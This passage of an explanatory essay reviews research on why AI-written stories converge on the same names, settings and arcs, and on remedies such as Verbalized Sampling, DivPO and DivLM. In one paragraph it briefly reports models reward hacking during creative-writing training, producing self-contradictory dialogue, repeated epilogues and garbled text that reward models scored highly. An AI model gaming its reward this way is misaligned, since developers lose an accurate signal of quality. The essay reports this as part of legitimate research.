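In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples rather than maximising a reward. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that this can leave a model either too uniform or too varied. They measure how often two answers to the same question match, and divide the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers match twice as often as people's, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

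They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth began close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it much too uniform, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. They repeated the experiment with computer programs, measuring structural similarity instead of exact matches. The two Qwen models began more varied than human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

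Neither experiment involved stories, but the reasoning should carry over. Skobelev and colleagues prove that as a model's output distribution approaches that of its examples, the variety of its output must approach the variety of the examples. More data therefore fixes a loss of variety, provided the examples are varied. A model that perfectly imitates thousands of similar stories will write similar stories. More preference data doesn't help in the same way, because it only makes the estimate of the raters' average preference more accurate. The best tuned model still turns a slight preference for one kind of story into a large difference in how often it writes that kind.

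### Which stories win?

The formula has two inputs, the starting model's probabilities and the rewards. Neither has to involve plots, so the formula applies equally to archetypes, heroes' names and the numbers 1 and 2. Without knowing the inputs, we can't predict whether the tuned model will produce more stories about lighthouses or about dragons.

Tuning may not even favor the kind of story that was most common to begin with. The earlier example treated each kind as a single item, but the exponent applies to individual texts. Suppose lighthouse stories make up 40% of a model's output, spread evenly over 400 texts, while dragon stories make up 20%, spread evenly over 20 texts. Each dragon text is ten times as likely as each lighthouse text. With an exponent of 3, dragon stories end up 50 times as common as lighthouse stories, although they started out half as common.

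Sharpening alone also never changes which of two individual texts or names is more likely, so it is a poor explanation for Elias, a rare name in contemporary novels. If a starting model used each name about as often as human writers do, typicality bias would favour the names that are already common. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that the favourite names depend on the model and the language. Sharpening could produce these differences if the starting models had different favourites, but it doesn't explain why they would.

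Tuning can reverse which of two story shapes is more common if their rewards differ enough. GPT-4 wrote steady rises ten times as often as steady falls, but in the films used for comparison, falls were about three times as common as rises. If its starting model matched the films, tuning must have multiplied the odds of a rise over a fall by about 33. With b at 0.1, that requires a reward gap of only 0.35, equivalent to raters choosing the happier story 59% of the time. The actual values for GPT-4 aren't public, but a slight preference for cheerful text would be enough. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds such a preference in human preference data, where the chosen answers express slightly more joy and love and slightly less anger than the rejected ones, and also tend to be a little longer.

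Tuning sometimes rewards bad writing, because reward models make mistakes and tuning amplifies whatever they score highly, whether or not any reader liked it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that needed penalties during training on creative writing, including dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, stories with one epilogue after another, and garbled text with stray foreign-language characters, which is very unlike typical writing.

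## Is the sameness inherited from popular literature?

The favourite stories that tuning amplifies might still come from human literature. If archetypes in human writing cause the sameness, a base model should write much the same stories again and again even before any tuning on human approval. The stories that models write most often should also be common in their training text.

### Lighthouses are rare in human writing

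Hamilton and Mimno tested the second prediction on 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. A language model extracted the names, places and occupations, and a statistical procedure reduced the list to 11 core words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

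The next step was to look for these words in contemporary novels and in the data used to train OLMo 3. The figures are occurrences per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Web fiction (pretraining) | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
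| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

The procedure selected words that were common in the models' stories, so some gap between those stories and novels was inevitable. Mayors are about seven times as common in the models' stories as in novels, which may reflect little more than that selection and a tendency to set stories in small towns. But the selection can't plausibly explain why lighthouses are about 550 times as common.

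Lighthouses are also rare in amateur fiction. Of 272,600 human stories from the Reddit forum, 235 (less than 0.1%) mention one, compared with about half of the models' stories. The Reddit writers were answering more specific prompts, so people asked only to "write a story" might choose a lighthouse more often, though surely not half the time.

Even if the lighthouse keeper is a modern version of the wise hermit, a common figure in human stories, an archetype of the solitary guardian doesn't explain why models choose him over the monks, night watchmen and gravediggers who also appear in human fiction. The four models also favor different names. Gemini uses "Elias" 10,752 times per million words and Claude about nine times, while GPT-5.4-Mini favors "Mara" and OLMo favors "Elara". A defender of archetypes could object that word counts don't measure story forms, but the evidence on story forms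 also counts against the second prediction, since GPT-4 favored steady rises over steady falls and human films didn't.

The text that follows the words "Write a story" on the web may be unlike fiction in general. Hamilton and Mimno didn't give their prompts to a base model, so lighthouses could in principle already be common in the stories it would produce. That would be a peculiarity of web pages containing writing exercises, not evidence that readers have preferred lighthouse stories for centuries.

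### Where could Elias have come from?

OLMo 3's developer has published its post-training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search that too. A classifier found 78,958 stories in it, and only 3,053 of them, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories | Containing a core word |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

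The paper's abstract emphasises that the words occur in preference data, which other companies have probably used too. The body is more cautious, and concludes that the words' frequency in the post-training data can't explain their dominance in the output. Most of the stories containing them are in the SFT data, but only because that stage has many more stories.

In the preference data, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the chosen answers, but a word's frequency in those means little without its frequency in the rejected ones. If lighthouses were equally common in both, the data would do little to make a model write about them, but if they were much rarer in the rejected answers, even a few hundred examples might matter.

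Tuning could still be the cause even if the core words are rare in the data, because small preferences can have large effects. Raising the share of stories with a core word from 4% to 88% multiplies the odds by about 190. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this requires a reward gap of about 0.52, which is equivalent to raters choosing such a story 63% of the time. This only illustrates the scale, since nobody has measured whether OLMo's raters or reward signals favor stories with lighthouses.

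The tracing shows that the favourite words are rare at every stage of the training data, but why training favours them is a conjecture. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it is sexual or crude. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment teaches models to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, which leaves the "safest" stories. The idea fits the old-fashioned occupations on the list, since a story about a village clockmaker needs neither, but they leave testing it to future work. Retraining a model without the 3,053 stories would be one way to test whether it learned to write about lighthouses from them.

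Another possibility is that models learned some of these habits from other models. "Elara" is virtually absent from the novels but occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training fiction, so whoever wrote that fiction was probably not imitating published novels. About three quarters of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also reports that the version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering learned during SFT from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Names could spread this way independently of human literature. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found Elara and Elias Thorne in stories by other models, even when the researchers discouraged the repetition of names.

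### Base models tell more varied stories

The first prediction is harder to test, because a base model asked for a story often produces repetitive text or something that isn't a story. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving every model the first 20 tokens of a human story. They chose 53 of the Reddit forum's prompts, each with at least 50 human stories. The base and tuned versions of five open models, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, then wrote 50 stories for each prompt.

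In all five, the tuned version's stories were less diverse in both wording and meaning. Tuned models normally receive their prompts in a chat format that base models don't use, and this format might have caused the difference, so Peeperkorn and colleagues also gave the tuned models the plain prompt. Their stories became more varied, but not as varied as the base models' stories.

They also estimated how much of the human range each model covered. They drew a sphere around each generated story, reaching to its third-nearest neighbour, and calculated the share of human stories that lay inside at least one sphere. That share fell after tuning. When they drew the spheres around the human stories instead, tuning increased the share of generated stories inside them. Tuned models more reliably produce something that resembles a human story, but their output resembles fewer of the stories people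 write.

The 50 stories for each prompt began with openings by 50 different people, which may have made every model look more varied than it is. But both versions of each model started from such openings, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two versions.

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss in OLMo 3 with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many really different texts a set contains. They generated 16 answers to each prompt, put the similarity of every pair into a matrix, and divided the matrix by 16. The score is

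V = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of that matrix. Sixteen identical stories score 1, and sixteen stories with nothing in common score 16. On story prompts the base model scored 6.9, and both fully tuned versions scored about 2.6. A person who asked the tuned model for 16 stories would get the variety of two or three.

The tuned stories weren't copies of one another. In the reasoning version, diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. According to a classifier that checks whether texts contradict each other, the tuned stories also still made different claims about what happened.

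The base model's variety included a lot of bad writing, so some of the variety lost in tuning must have been stories that nobody would want. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A model may be a biased judge of other models' prose, but the margin is too large to dismiss.

Other versions of OLMo 3 show that further training doesn't have to narrow a model's stories. The developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model, skipping both SFT and DPO, with rewards for tasks such as mathematics and programming. These versions kept roughly all of the base model's diversity on story prompts, but they were no better at writing, since the judge preferred their stories about half the time. They were trained on the same human literature as the tuned models, so whatever archetypes it contains were not enough to make their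 stories as similar as the tuned models' stories.

These studies differ on which stage reduces diversity most. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that DPO reduced diversity far more than SFT in both of their OLMo models, while the final stage of reinforcement learning had little effect. Karouzos and colleagues found that the answer depends on the training data. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 lost 62% of its diversity in meaning at SFT and only 4% at DPO, while the version that answers directly lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. They think the reasoning version lost more at SFT because its training examples came from only two models. The comparison is imperfect because the direct version started from the reasoning version's SFT model.

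If they are right, some of the sameness arises when models imitate a narrow set of examples, before any rater or reward model compares answers. That would weaken the pessimist's argument that human approval causes the sameness.

Hamilton's 2024 study is consistent with a loss during tuning but adds little evidence, because none of its three OpenAI models was a base model. The oldest had only instruction tuning, the second also had RLHF, and gpt-3.5-turbo had further training for conversation. A topic-finding program detected no coherent topic in most of the two older models' stories, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo's stories kept returning to subjects such as a villager named Kofi and a tree.

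### Three kinds of flatness

Stories can be alike in how they unfold as well as in what they contain. Li and colleagues examined this in continuations that four versions of OLMo wrote for stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and an open website.

To measure thematic movement, they turned each sentence into an embedding and calculated the distance from one sentence to the next. Their score is the coefficient of variation,

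CV = standard deviation of the distances / mean distance

Suppose the distances in one passage are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6, because it stays on one subject and then jumps to another. Its CV is about 0.23. A passage with four distances of 1.15 has the same total distance but a CV of zero.

For emotion, they used the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity. For style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content, averaged them over each continuation, and measured how widely the averages were spread. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

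| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic CV | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41% | 79% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Style variance (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The thematic result is the clearest evidence against inheritance. The base model's CV was a little below the human level for *The New Yorker*, equal to it for the workshop stories, and slightly above it for the website. Tuning then lowered the CV for all three, meaning the model's steps became more even in length. The tuned model's average step was slightly longer than a human writer's, so it wasn't staying closer to the subject.

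The emotional result doesn't fit the inheritance explanation either, because the base model wrote more excitedly than human writers and the tuned model more calmly. After tuning, though, sentences expressing sadness or loss were slightly more common than in the human stories, as were those expressing fear or nervousness.

The figure of six times the human variance in style is much less reliable. Base continuations averaged 12 sentences, against 56 for the human endings, and averages over fewer sentences vary more. When Li and colleagues compared only eight sentences from each continuation, the ratio fell from six to 2.5. Giving the base model the same written instruction as the tuned models, without any tuning, reduced its variance from 3.0 to 0.70 on a matched set of stories. The final model's variance was 0.37. Much of the base model's apparent range probably came from the lack of a clear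 instruction about what to write.

For the workshop and website stories, the base model varied slightly less than the human authors even without the instruction, with variances of 0.75 and 0.95. The base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 also varied less, with variances between 0.39 and 0.82 across the three sources. Some narrowing of style therefore seems to occur before tuning. Shared archetypes can't account for it, because the human authors share them too and still varied more. It looks more like the models failed to learn everything in the human text.

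In those three model families, tuning reduced stylistic variance in five of the nine comparisons and increased it in four, but it lowered thematic unevenness and emotional intensity in all nine.

The best evidence that tuning narrowed OLMo's style comes from comparing versions of the model with each other rather than with human writers. Li and colleagues had each version continue every opening five times and measured the spread among the five continuations. The spread was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RLVR. The SFT and DPO versions received the same instruction, so a difference in prompts can't explain the large drop between them.

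### Is it just good editing?

A human editor might well cut the melodrama from a base model's story, smooth its transitions and make its style consistent. On this reading, tuning makes a model write more professionally, and the variety it removes consists mostly of mistakes.

Li and colleagues reject this for two reasons. The first is that tuning overshoots the human level and leaves the model further from it than before. Their figures only partly support this. For neutral sentences, the tuned model is 16 percentage points away from the *New Yorker* writers, compared with 15 for the base model. But on the measure of conflict, surprise and curiosity, tuning brought the model closer to those writers, from 38 points above their level to 20 points below it.

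Their second reason is stronger. The tuned model's emotional level differs most from that of the *New Yorker* stories, which professional editors worked on. The gap is about 20 points, compared with six or seven for the other two sources.

An editor also has to fit the changes to each story. One who ended every manuscript in much the same way would be a bad editor, even if every ending were an improvement. The three groups of human endings differed by up to 17.8 points in the share of sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, while the tuned model's endings differed by only 3.3. On a measure of stylistic distance, the largest gap between two sources fell from 0.61 for the human endings to 0.01 for the model's. The model was given at least 40% of each story and told to keep the same tone and style, but it still ended a *New Yorker* story in much the same way as one from a free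 website.

Nobody has asked readers whether they notice the sameness. Li and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the stories and say that reader studies are the most important next step.

### Popular taste by another route

The pessimist can still argue that popular fiction influences models indirectly, because raters grew up on popular stories and their preferences push models towards familiar ones. Archetypes would then have little effect on base models but a large effect on tuned models.

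Some evidence suggests that the sameness is inherited from popular literature. During tuning, OLMo's style moved away from *The New Yorker* (the distance rose from 0.25 to 0.52) and towards the workshop stories (the distance fell from 0.09 to 0.02). It remained close to the website stories throughout.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 and two tuned versions write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems, judging which was more original, which was more pleasant, or which they preferred. They rated the base model's poem the most original on all four subjects and the most pleasant on none. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If raters judge stories in the same way, tuning on their choices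 will make stories more pleasant but no more original.

However, that study was small, used very short poems, and looked at pleasantness rather than plot. It also doesn't show where the raters got their tastes. A GPT model, rather than a person, judged some of the preference pairs for the version of OLMo that answers directly.

The tuned model does not simply reproduce ordinary fiction either. Its endings were more even and less emotional than those of the amateur writers whose style it had moved towards. The ordinary fiction in this comparison consisted of 230 stories from workshops and 100 from one website. Li and colleagues tested no bestsellers, romances or thrillers, so the model could still match commercially popular fiction more closely.

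The evidence also depends heavily on OLMo, because its developer releases a model from every stage of training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the base versions of the models that wrote about lighthouses, so outside researchers can't check whether those models lost their variety at the same stage.

A different experiment by West and Potts illustrates how tuning could amplify a preference that models inherit from people. They asked Llama models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick. The base version's answers were much more evenly spread, but 7 was still the most common. The base model had apparently inherited a slight preference for 7 from people, and tuning exaggerated it. Happy endings or recoveries from misfortune might have become common in models' stories in the same way. This would explain the lighthouse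 only if it were already a slight favourite in human writing, and so far nobody has found that it is.

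## Can models be made to write more varied stories?

If models wrote similar stories because there are few archetypes, changing the prompts or training wouldn't make the stories more varied, since neither changes the number of archetypes. So if such a change does make the plots more varied, that is evidence of another cause. A change that only varies the characters' names isn't evidence against the archetype explanation, because a model that stops calling its heroes Elias may still tell the same story about them.

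### Changing the sampling settings

Besides temperature, many programs offer a setting called top-p. The program keeps possible next tokens, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. Suppose a hero's name could be Elias, Mara, Tom or Ngozi, with probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. A top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three and rules out Ngozi. Because top-p can only remove options, it can't add variety, and setting it to 1 has no effect.

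*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* tried 20 combinations of temperature and top-p on three versions of a small OLMo model. Top-p had no consistent effect. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the self-similarity of the SFT version's stories from 99.2% to 76.9%, but made little difference to the versions that had also been preference-tuned. Even at 1.0, an automated judge rarely found the SFT version's stories closer to a human story than to another model's.

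The test stopped at a temperature of 1.0, the usual setting, so it didn't measure the effect of higher temperatures, which tend to damage quality. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem, because quality fell sharply.

### Asking for something else

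A reader who wants a different story can ask a model for one. In another test from *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, groups of models took turns writing from the same prompt. Each model received all the stories the group had written so far and an instruction to make the next one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but model-written stories were still much closer to one another than to stories written by people.

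The judge in this test only decided which of two stories was closer to a third. If the instruction made all the models' stories more different from one another, but they were still closer to one another than to the human stories, the judge would choose as before. So the instruction may have helped more than the test could detect, but the models' stories clearly hadn't become interchangeable with people's.

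Zhang and colleagues, who blame mode collapse partly on typicality bias, devised a more elaborate request called Verbalized Sampling. It works as follows:

1. Ask for several stories at once, each with a probability.
2. To get stranger stories, ask only for those with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%.
3. Repeat the request until there are enough stories. Asking for too many at once lowers their quality.

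In their example, they use the system prompt to request five responses, each with a numeric probability, sampled at random from either the full distribution or its tails. The user then types "Write a short story about a bear."

Verbalized Sampling is based on the idea that a tuned model gives the most typical answer to any request. A model asked for one story therefore writes a typical story, but it gives a varied set when asked for a distribution of stories, because a varied set is the typical answer to that request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found the same gap between describing and sampling that Verbalized Sampling exploits.

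One of the test prompts was the opening "Without a goodbye,". Asked directly, the model wrote three times that Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold. With Verbalized Sampling, its three stories were about a friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. All three are still about a sudden loss, but the opening more or less requires that.

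People then rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several at once | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several at once, with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Stories improved the least. The paper's headline figure, a gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times in creative writing, comes from an automated measure of similarity in meaning. It is also unclear whether raters compared the stories' plots, because the order in which the paper lists the criteria assigns plot to poems and style to stories, probably by mistake.

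For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several at once, and asking for probabilities as well added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions with many right answers. Allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked to list them all, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For stories, the gain seems to have come from the probabilities, since asking for a plain list barely helped.

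Verbalized Sampling reduced quality somewhat. Larger models lost less quality and gained more variety. A version that tells the model to reason first improved quality in the larger models.

The most informative result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured the diversity of poems by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at different stages of its tuning. The base model's poems scored 45.4%. After DPO, the model's poems scored 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30%, two thirds of the original score, with Verbalized Sampling. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model, so the tuned model must still have been capable of most of the original variety. If the same is true of stories, their sameness comes from the model's default behavior rather than a limit on what it can write.

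These gains don't contradict the poor results for temperature and for requests to be different, because nobody has tested Verbalized Sampling in the same way. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare its stories with stories that people wrote from the same prompts, so we don't know how close it comes to human variety.

### Banning the favourite names

Names are easier to count than plots. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied 20 models and measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. It averaged 7.3% when the models chose names freely. Telling them to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names and telling it not to use them cut the chance to about 1.6%.

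The forbidden names almost disappeared, but others took their place. Gemma 3 used Hemlock 44 times, and a version of Gemma trained to avoid clichés used Fitzwilliam 51 times. Llama 3.3 70B had seldom named its characters, but with the list it named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. On average, the ban still removed more than three quarters of the repetition, which doesn't support Mozo Quesada and colleagues' claim that the new names were as concentrated as the old ones. The worse side effect was that names became less natural. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in official records fell from 52% to 20%.

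Their own method, speculative naming, has the model write the story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names, each with a probability. A program rejects any set containing a name that already accounts for at least 2% of the characters in the model's earlier stories or in the current batch, then picks the most probable remaining set. This lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept 44% of English names real, but used 3.3 times as many tokens. Asking for five sets with probabilities, which is Verbalized Sampling applied to names, removed 89% of the repetition on its own, and the rejection rule raised that to 95%.

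Three readers compared small samples of these stories with ordinary ones, without knowing which was which, and had no significant preference. But the method only replaces names, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues say their results don't establish that the plots became more varied.

### Rewarding good stories that are rare

Ordinary preference tuning takes no account of how often a model has told a story. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method that Lanchantin and colleagues propose, changes this by choosing different pairs of stories to train on:

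1. The model writes a number of stories from one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Stories that score close to the best form a high group, and those that score close to the worst form a low group. A setting called ρ decides how close is close enough, as a percentage of the range between the best and worst scores.
3. The rarest story in the high group becomes the chosen one, and the most common story in the low group becomes the rejected one.
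4. The model trains on this pair in the same way as in DPO.

Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words, or the opinion of another language model. Here is an invented set of six stories, scored from 0 to 1, in which the last column treats each story as a single option that the model might pick:

| Story | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Moving lighthouse story | 1.0 | 30% |
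| Charming clockmaker story | 0.9 | 20% |
| Tense divorce hearing | 0.8 | 2% |
| Passable dragon story | 0.5 | 10% |
| Clumsy lighthouse story | 0.2 | 25% |
| Garbled text | 0.0 | 1% |

DPO often pairs the best story with the worst. Here, it chooses the moving story about a lighthouse and rejects the garbled text, so the model learns to write more about lighthouses and to avoid a mistake it rarely makes. With ρ at 30%, the high group contains the top three stories and the low group contains the bottom two, so DivPO chooses the story about the divorce hearing and rejects the clumsy one about a lighthouse.

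Call the chosen story c and the rejected one r. As before, p is the starting model, q is the model in training and b is the penalty weight. Training minimises

L = −log σ( b log( q(c) / p(c) ) − b log( q(r) / p(r) ) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start q and p are the same, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and L is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the chosen story becomes more likely than it was and the rejected one less likely. With b at 0.1, making c ten times as likely and r a tenth as likely brings L down to 0.49. This is exactly the DPO objective, so all the extra variety has to come from the choice of pairs.

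DivPO adds a kind of satiation, like that of readers. A good story is more likely to be the preferred one in a training pair if the model seldom writes it. It loses that advantage as it becomes common, provided the developers keep generating new pairs during training.

Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO increased story diversity by 74.6% over DPO, with a 6.4% loss in quality, as measured on lists of five keywords that could go into a story with a given title. When an unmodified Llama model turned the lists into paragraph-long stories, the ones based on DivPO's keywords contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and scored about 2% lower for quality. With ρ at 50%, the stories had 30% more distinct words and scored 7% lower for quality. More varied keywords probably change what happens in a story as well as its wording, but the researchers didn't measure plots or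 compare the results with human stories.

### How close does training get to human variety?

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual pairs but gives more weight to stories that differ from the others written for the same prompt. The method measures this difference with embeddings, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In the strongest result for any remedy discussed here, the best model, with 8 billion parameters, produced writing that was as diverse as a set of human-written texts and close to GPT-4o's in quality.

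Another team had trouble reproducing it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B with different data, and only 1.7% of the resulting stories were complete. The paper compares it with another method, DQO, and with its own, DivLM. People rated sets of five stories on scales from 1 to 5, while the second column gives the average distance between the embeddings of a model's stories, relative to human stories for the same prompts:

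| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Distance (human = 100%) | Rated diversity | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | – | – |
| DQO | 45% | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| Chung and colleagues' method, retrained | 79% | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 76% | 3.87 | 4.02 |

The retrained version may have failed because of the new data or settings, so its failure doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. It does show that distance alone can be misleading, because unfinished stories can be far apart.

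DivLM trains the base model on 18 million more tokens of fiction, then restores 60% of the changes that instruction tuning had made to it. Reinforcement learning follows, in groups of ten stories. A story that fails basic checks, such as having an ending and following the prompt, earns only its quality score. A story that passes also earns a diversity score, which depends on how its genre, style, tone and names compare with those of the other nine. For a story with one named character, the name's part of the score is

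(1 − k / 9)⁵

where k is the number of other stories in the group that use the same name. A name that no other story uses scores 1, a name that one other uses scores 0.55, and a name that four others use scores 0.05. A second Elias is already expensive.

After training, sets of ten stories covered an average of 3.4 of the nine genres on the researchers' list, up from 1.9. DivLM therefore varies genre as well as wording, though most sets still left out more than half of the genres. A Gemma model gained less, reaching 60% of the human distance. The quality scores are encouraging, but raters didn't see stories by the original Llama model, so we can't tell whether they would have liked those more.

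A model can come close to people on one measure of variety while getting worse on another. When the researchers rewarded embedding distance instead of genre, style, tone and names, the model reached 77% of the human distance, but its stories were less varied in style than the original model's.

Developers can also set human variety as the target. Skobelev and colleagues, who brought models close to the human level on surveys and programs by fine-tuning them on enough human examples, prove that

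|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL

Here C(p) is the rate at which two human answers match, C(q) is the rate at which two model answers match, and KL is the model's divergence from the human distribution. KL can be tiny for a survey question with a few possible answers, but it adds up over a story. A model that diverged by only 0.001 per token would have a KL of 1 after 1,000 tokens, and the theorem would then allow any gap between C(p) and C(q) from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning might still work for stories, but the theorem can't guarantee it in practice, and nobody has published an experiment that tests it.

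Some related ideas seem promising, but there is little evidence about fiction so far. Song describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on varied valid outputs to control stylistic variation. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* starts earlier, by adding notes about meaning to pretraining documents. Post-training is then designed to preserve the variety of those notes while teaching the model to follow instructions.

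### Do the plots change too?

A defender of archetypes could accept all these gains and point out that an archetype leaves names, words, genre and tone open. If only the forms are scarce, we should expect remedies to add variety to everything else.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* gives this objection some support. It finds that stories' emotional arcs and openings still lose variety under training methods designed to preserve it. Varied wording evidently doesn't produce varied arcs. But the paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward, such as a slight liking for one kind of arc. That would be a fault in the training. If archetypes had set the limit, the arcs would have been just as uniform before training.

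A more direct remedy is to ask for a particular story arc. Tian and colleagues did this with GPT-4, and it worked about half the time, so a model may be able to write tragedies even if it usually writes something else. A program could draw an arc at random for each story and add it to the prompt. The mix would probably still lean towards the model's usual arcs because some requests would fail, and nobody has tested whether newer models do better.

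### Training a model on one author

Fine-tuning a model on a particular author's books changes its style more thoroughly than a prompt does. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers trained in creative writing compete with three leading models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Judges compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models were only prompted, expert judges preferred the human passages more than 80% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the models' passages about 62% of the time. Lay readers tended to prefer the models' passages in both cases.

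An earlier paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), reports the same reversal among experts. It also reports that AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. So fine-tuning can remove a model's usual style with no apparent loss of quality, although it can also make the model reproduce books it has memorised.

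The judges compared single passages of at most a few hundred words, which are too short to reveal much about plot or to show how varied a hundred stories would be. A model that learned perfectly from one novelist would have that novelist's range, so a user who asked it for a hundred stories would get them in the novelist's manner instead of the model's default one. If the novelist's books all resemble one another, the stories might be even more alike than those the model wrote by default.

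Variety across a set of stories would have to come from using many such models. A service that picked one of 50 at random for each story would add at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of variety, and two stories would share an author's style only 2% of the time. If readers chose the models, most might pick the same few famous authors, and much of that variety would be lost.

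## What happens when model-written stories feed back into training and into human writing?

The claim that generative models *will* converge on derivative stories is about change over time, but most of the evidence so far compares models at a single moment. A model can tell the same story thousands of times without making other models' or people's stories more alike. The sameness could grow, however, if new models train on old models' stories, if models keep rewriting each other's texts, or if people who use models begin to write like them.

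### Rare stories disappear first

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories and developers train the next model on those alone. A kind of story that makes up 1% of the first model's output will almost certainly appear among them. A kind that makes up 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. In general that chance is

(1 − p)^M

where p is the share of that kind and M is the number of stories. If the next model learns only from this sample, it gives the missing kind a probability of zero, and its successors can't bring it back.

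Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. A series of models first loses the rare cases, and later its output has little variety. In the simplest version, where each model learns its sample perfectly, chance eventually leaves only one kind of story, and each kind's probability of being the one left equals its original share. If lighthouse stories started at 40%, they would end up as the only kind 40% of the time, even if nobody preferred them.

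*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) points out that the same mathematics describes genetic drift, in which a gene can spread through a small population by luck. Chance can remove very rare stories quickly, but it can't make a large and varied body of fiction uniform within any period that matters. If each new sample of M stories replaces the last, the probability that two random stories are of different kinds falls by a fraction 1/M per generation. That probability takes about 690 generations to halve with 1,000 stories, and about 690,000 with a million.

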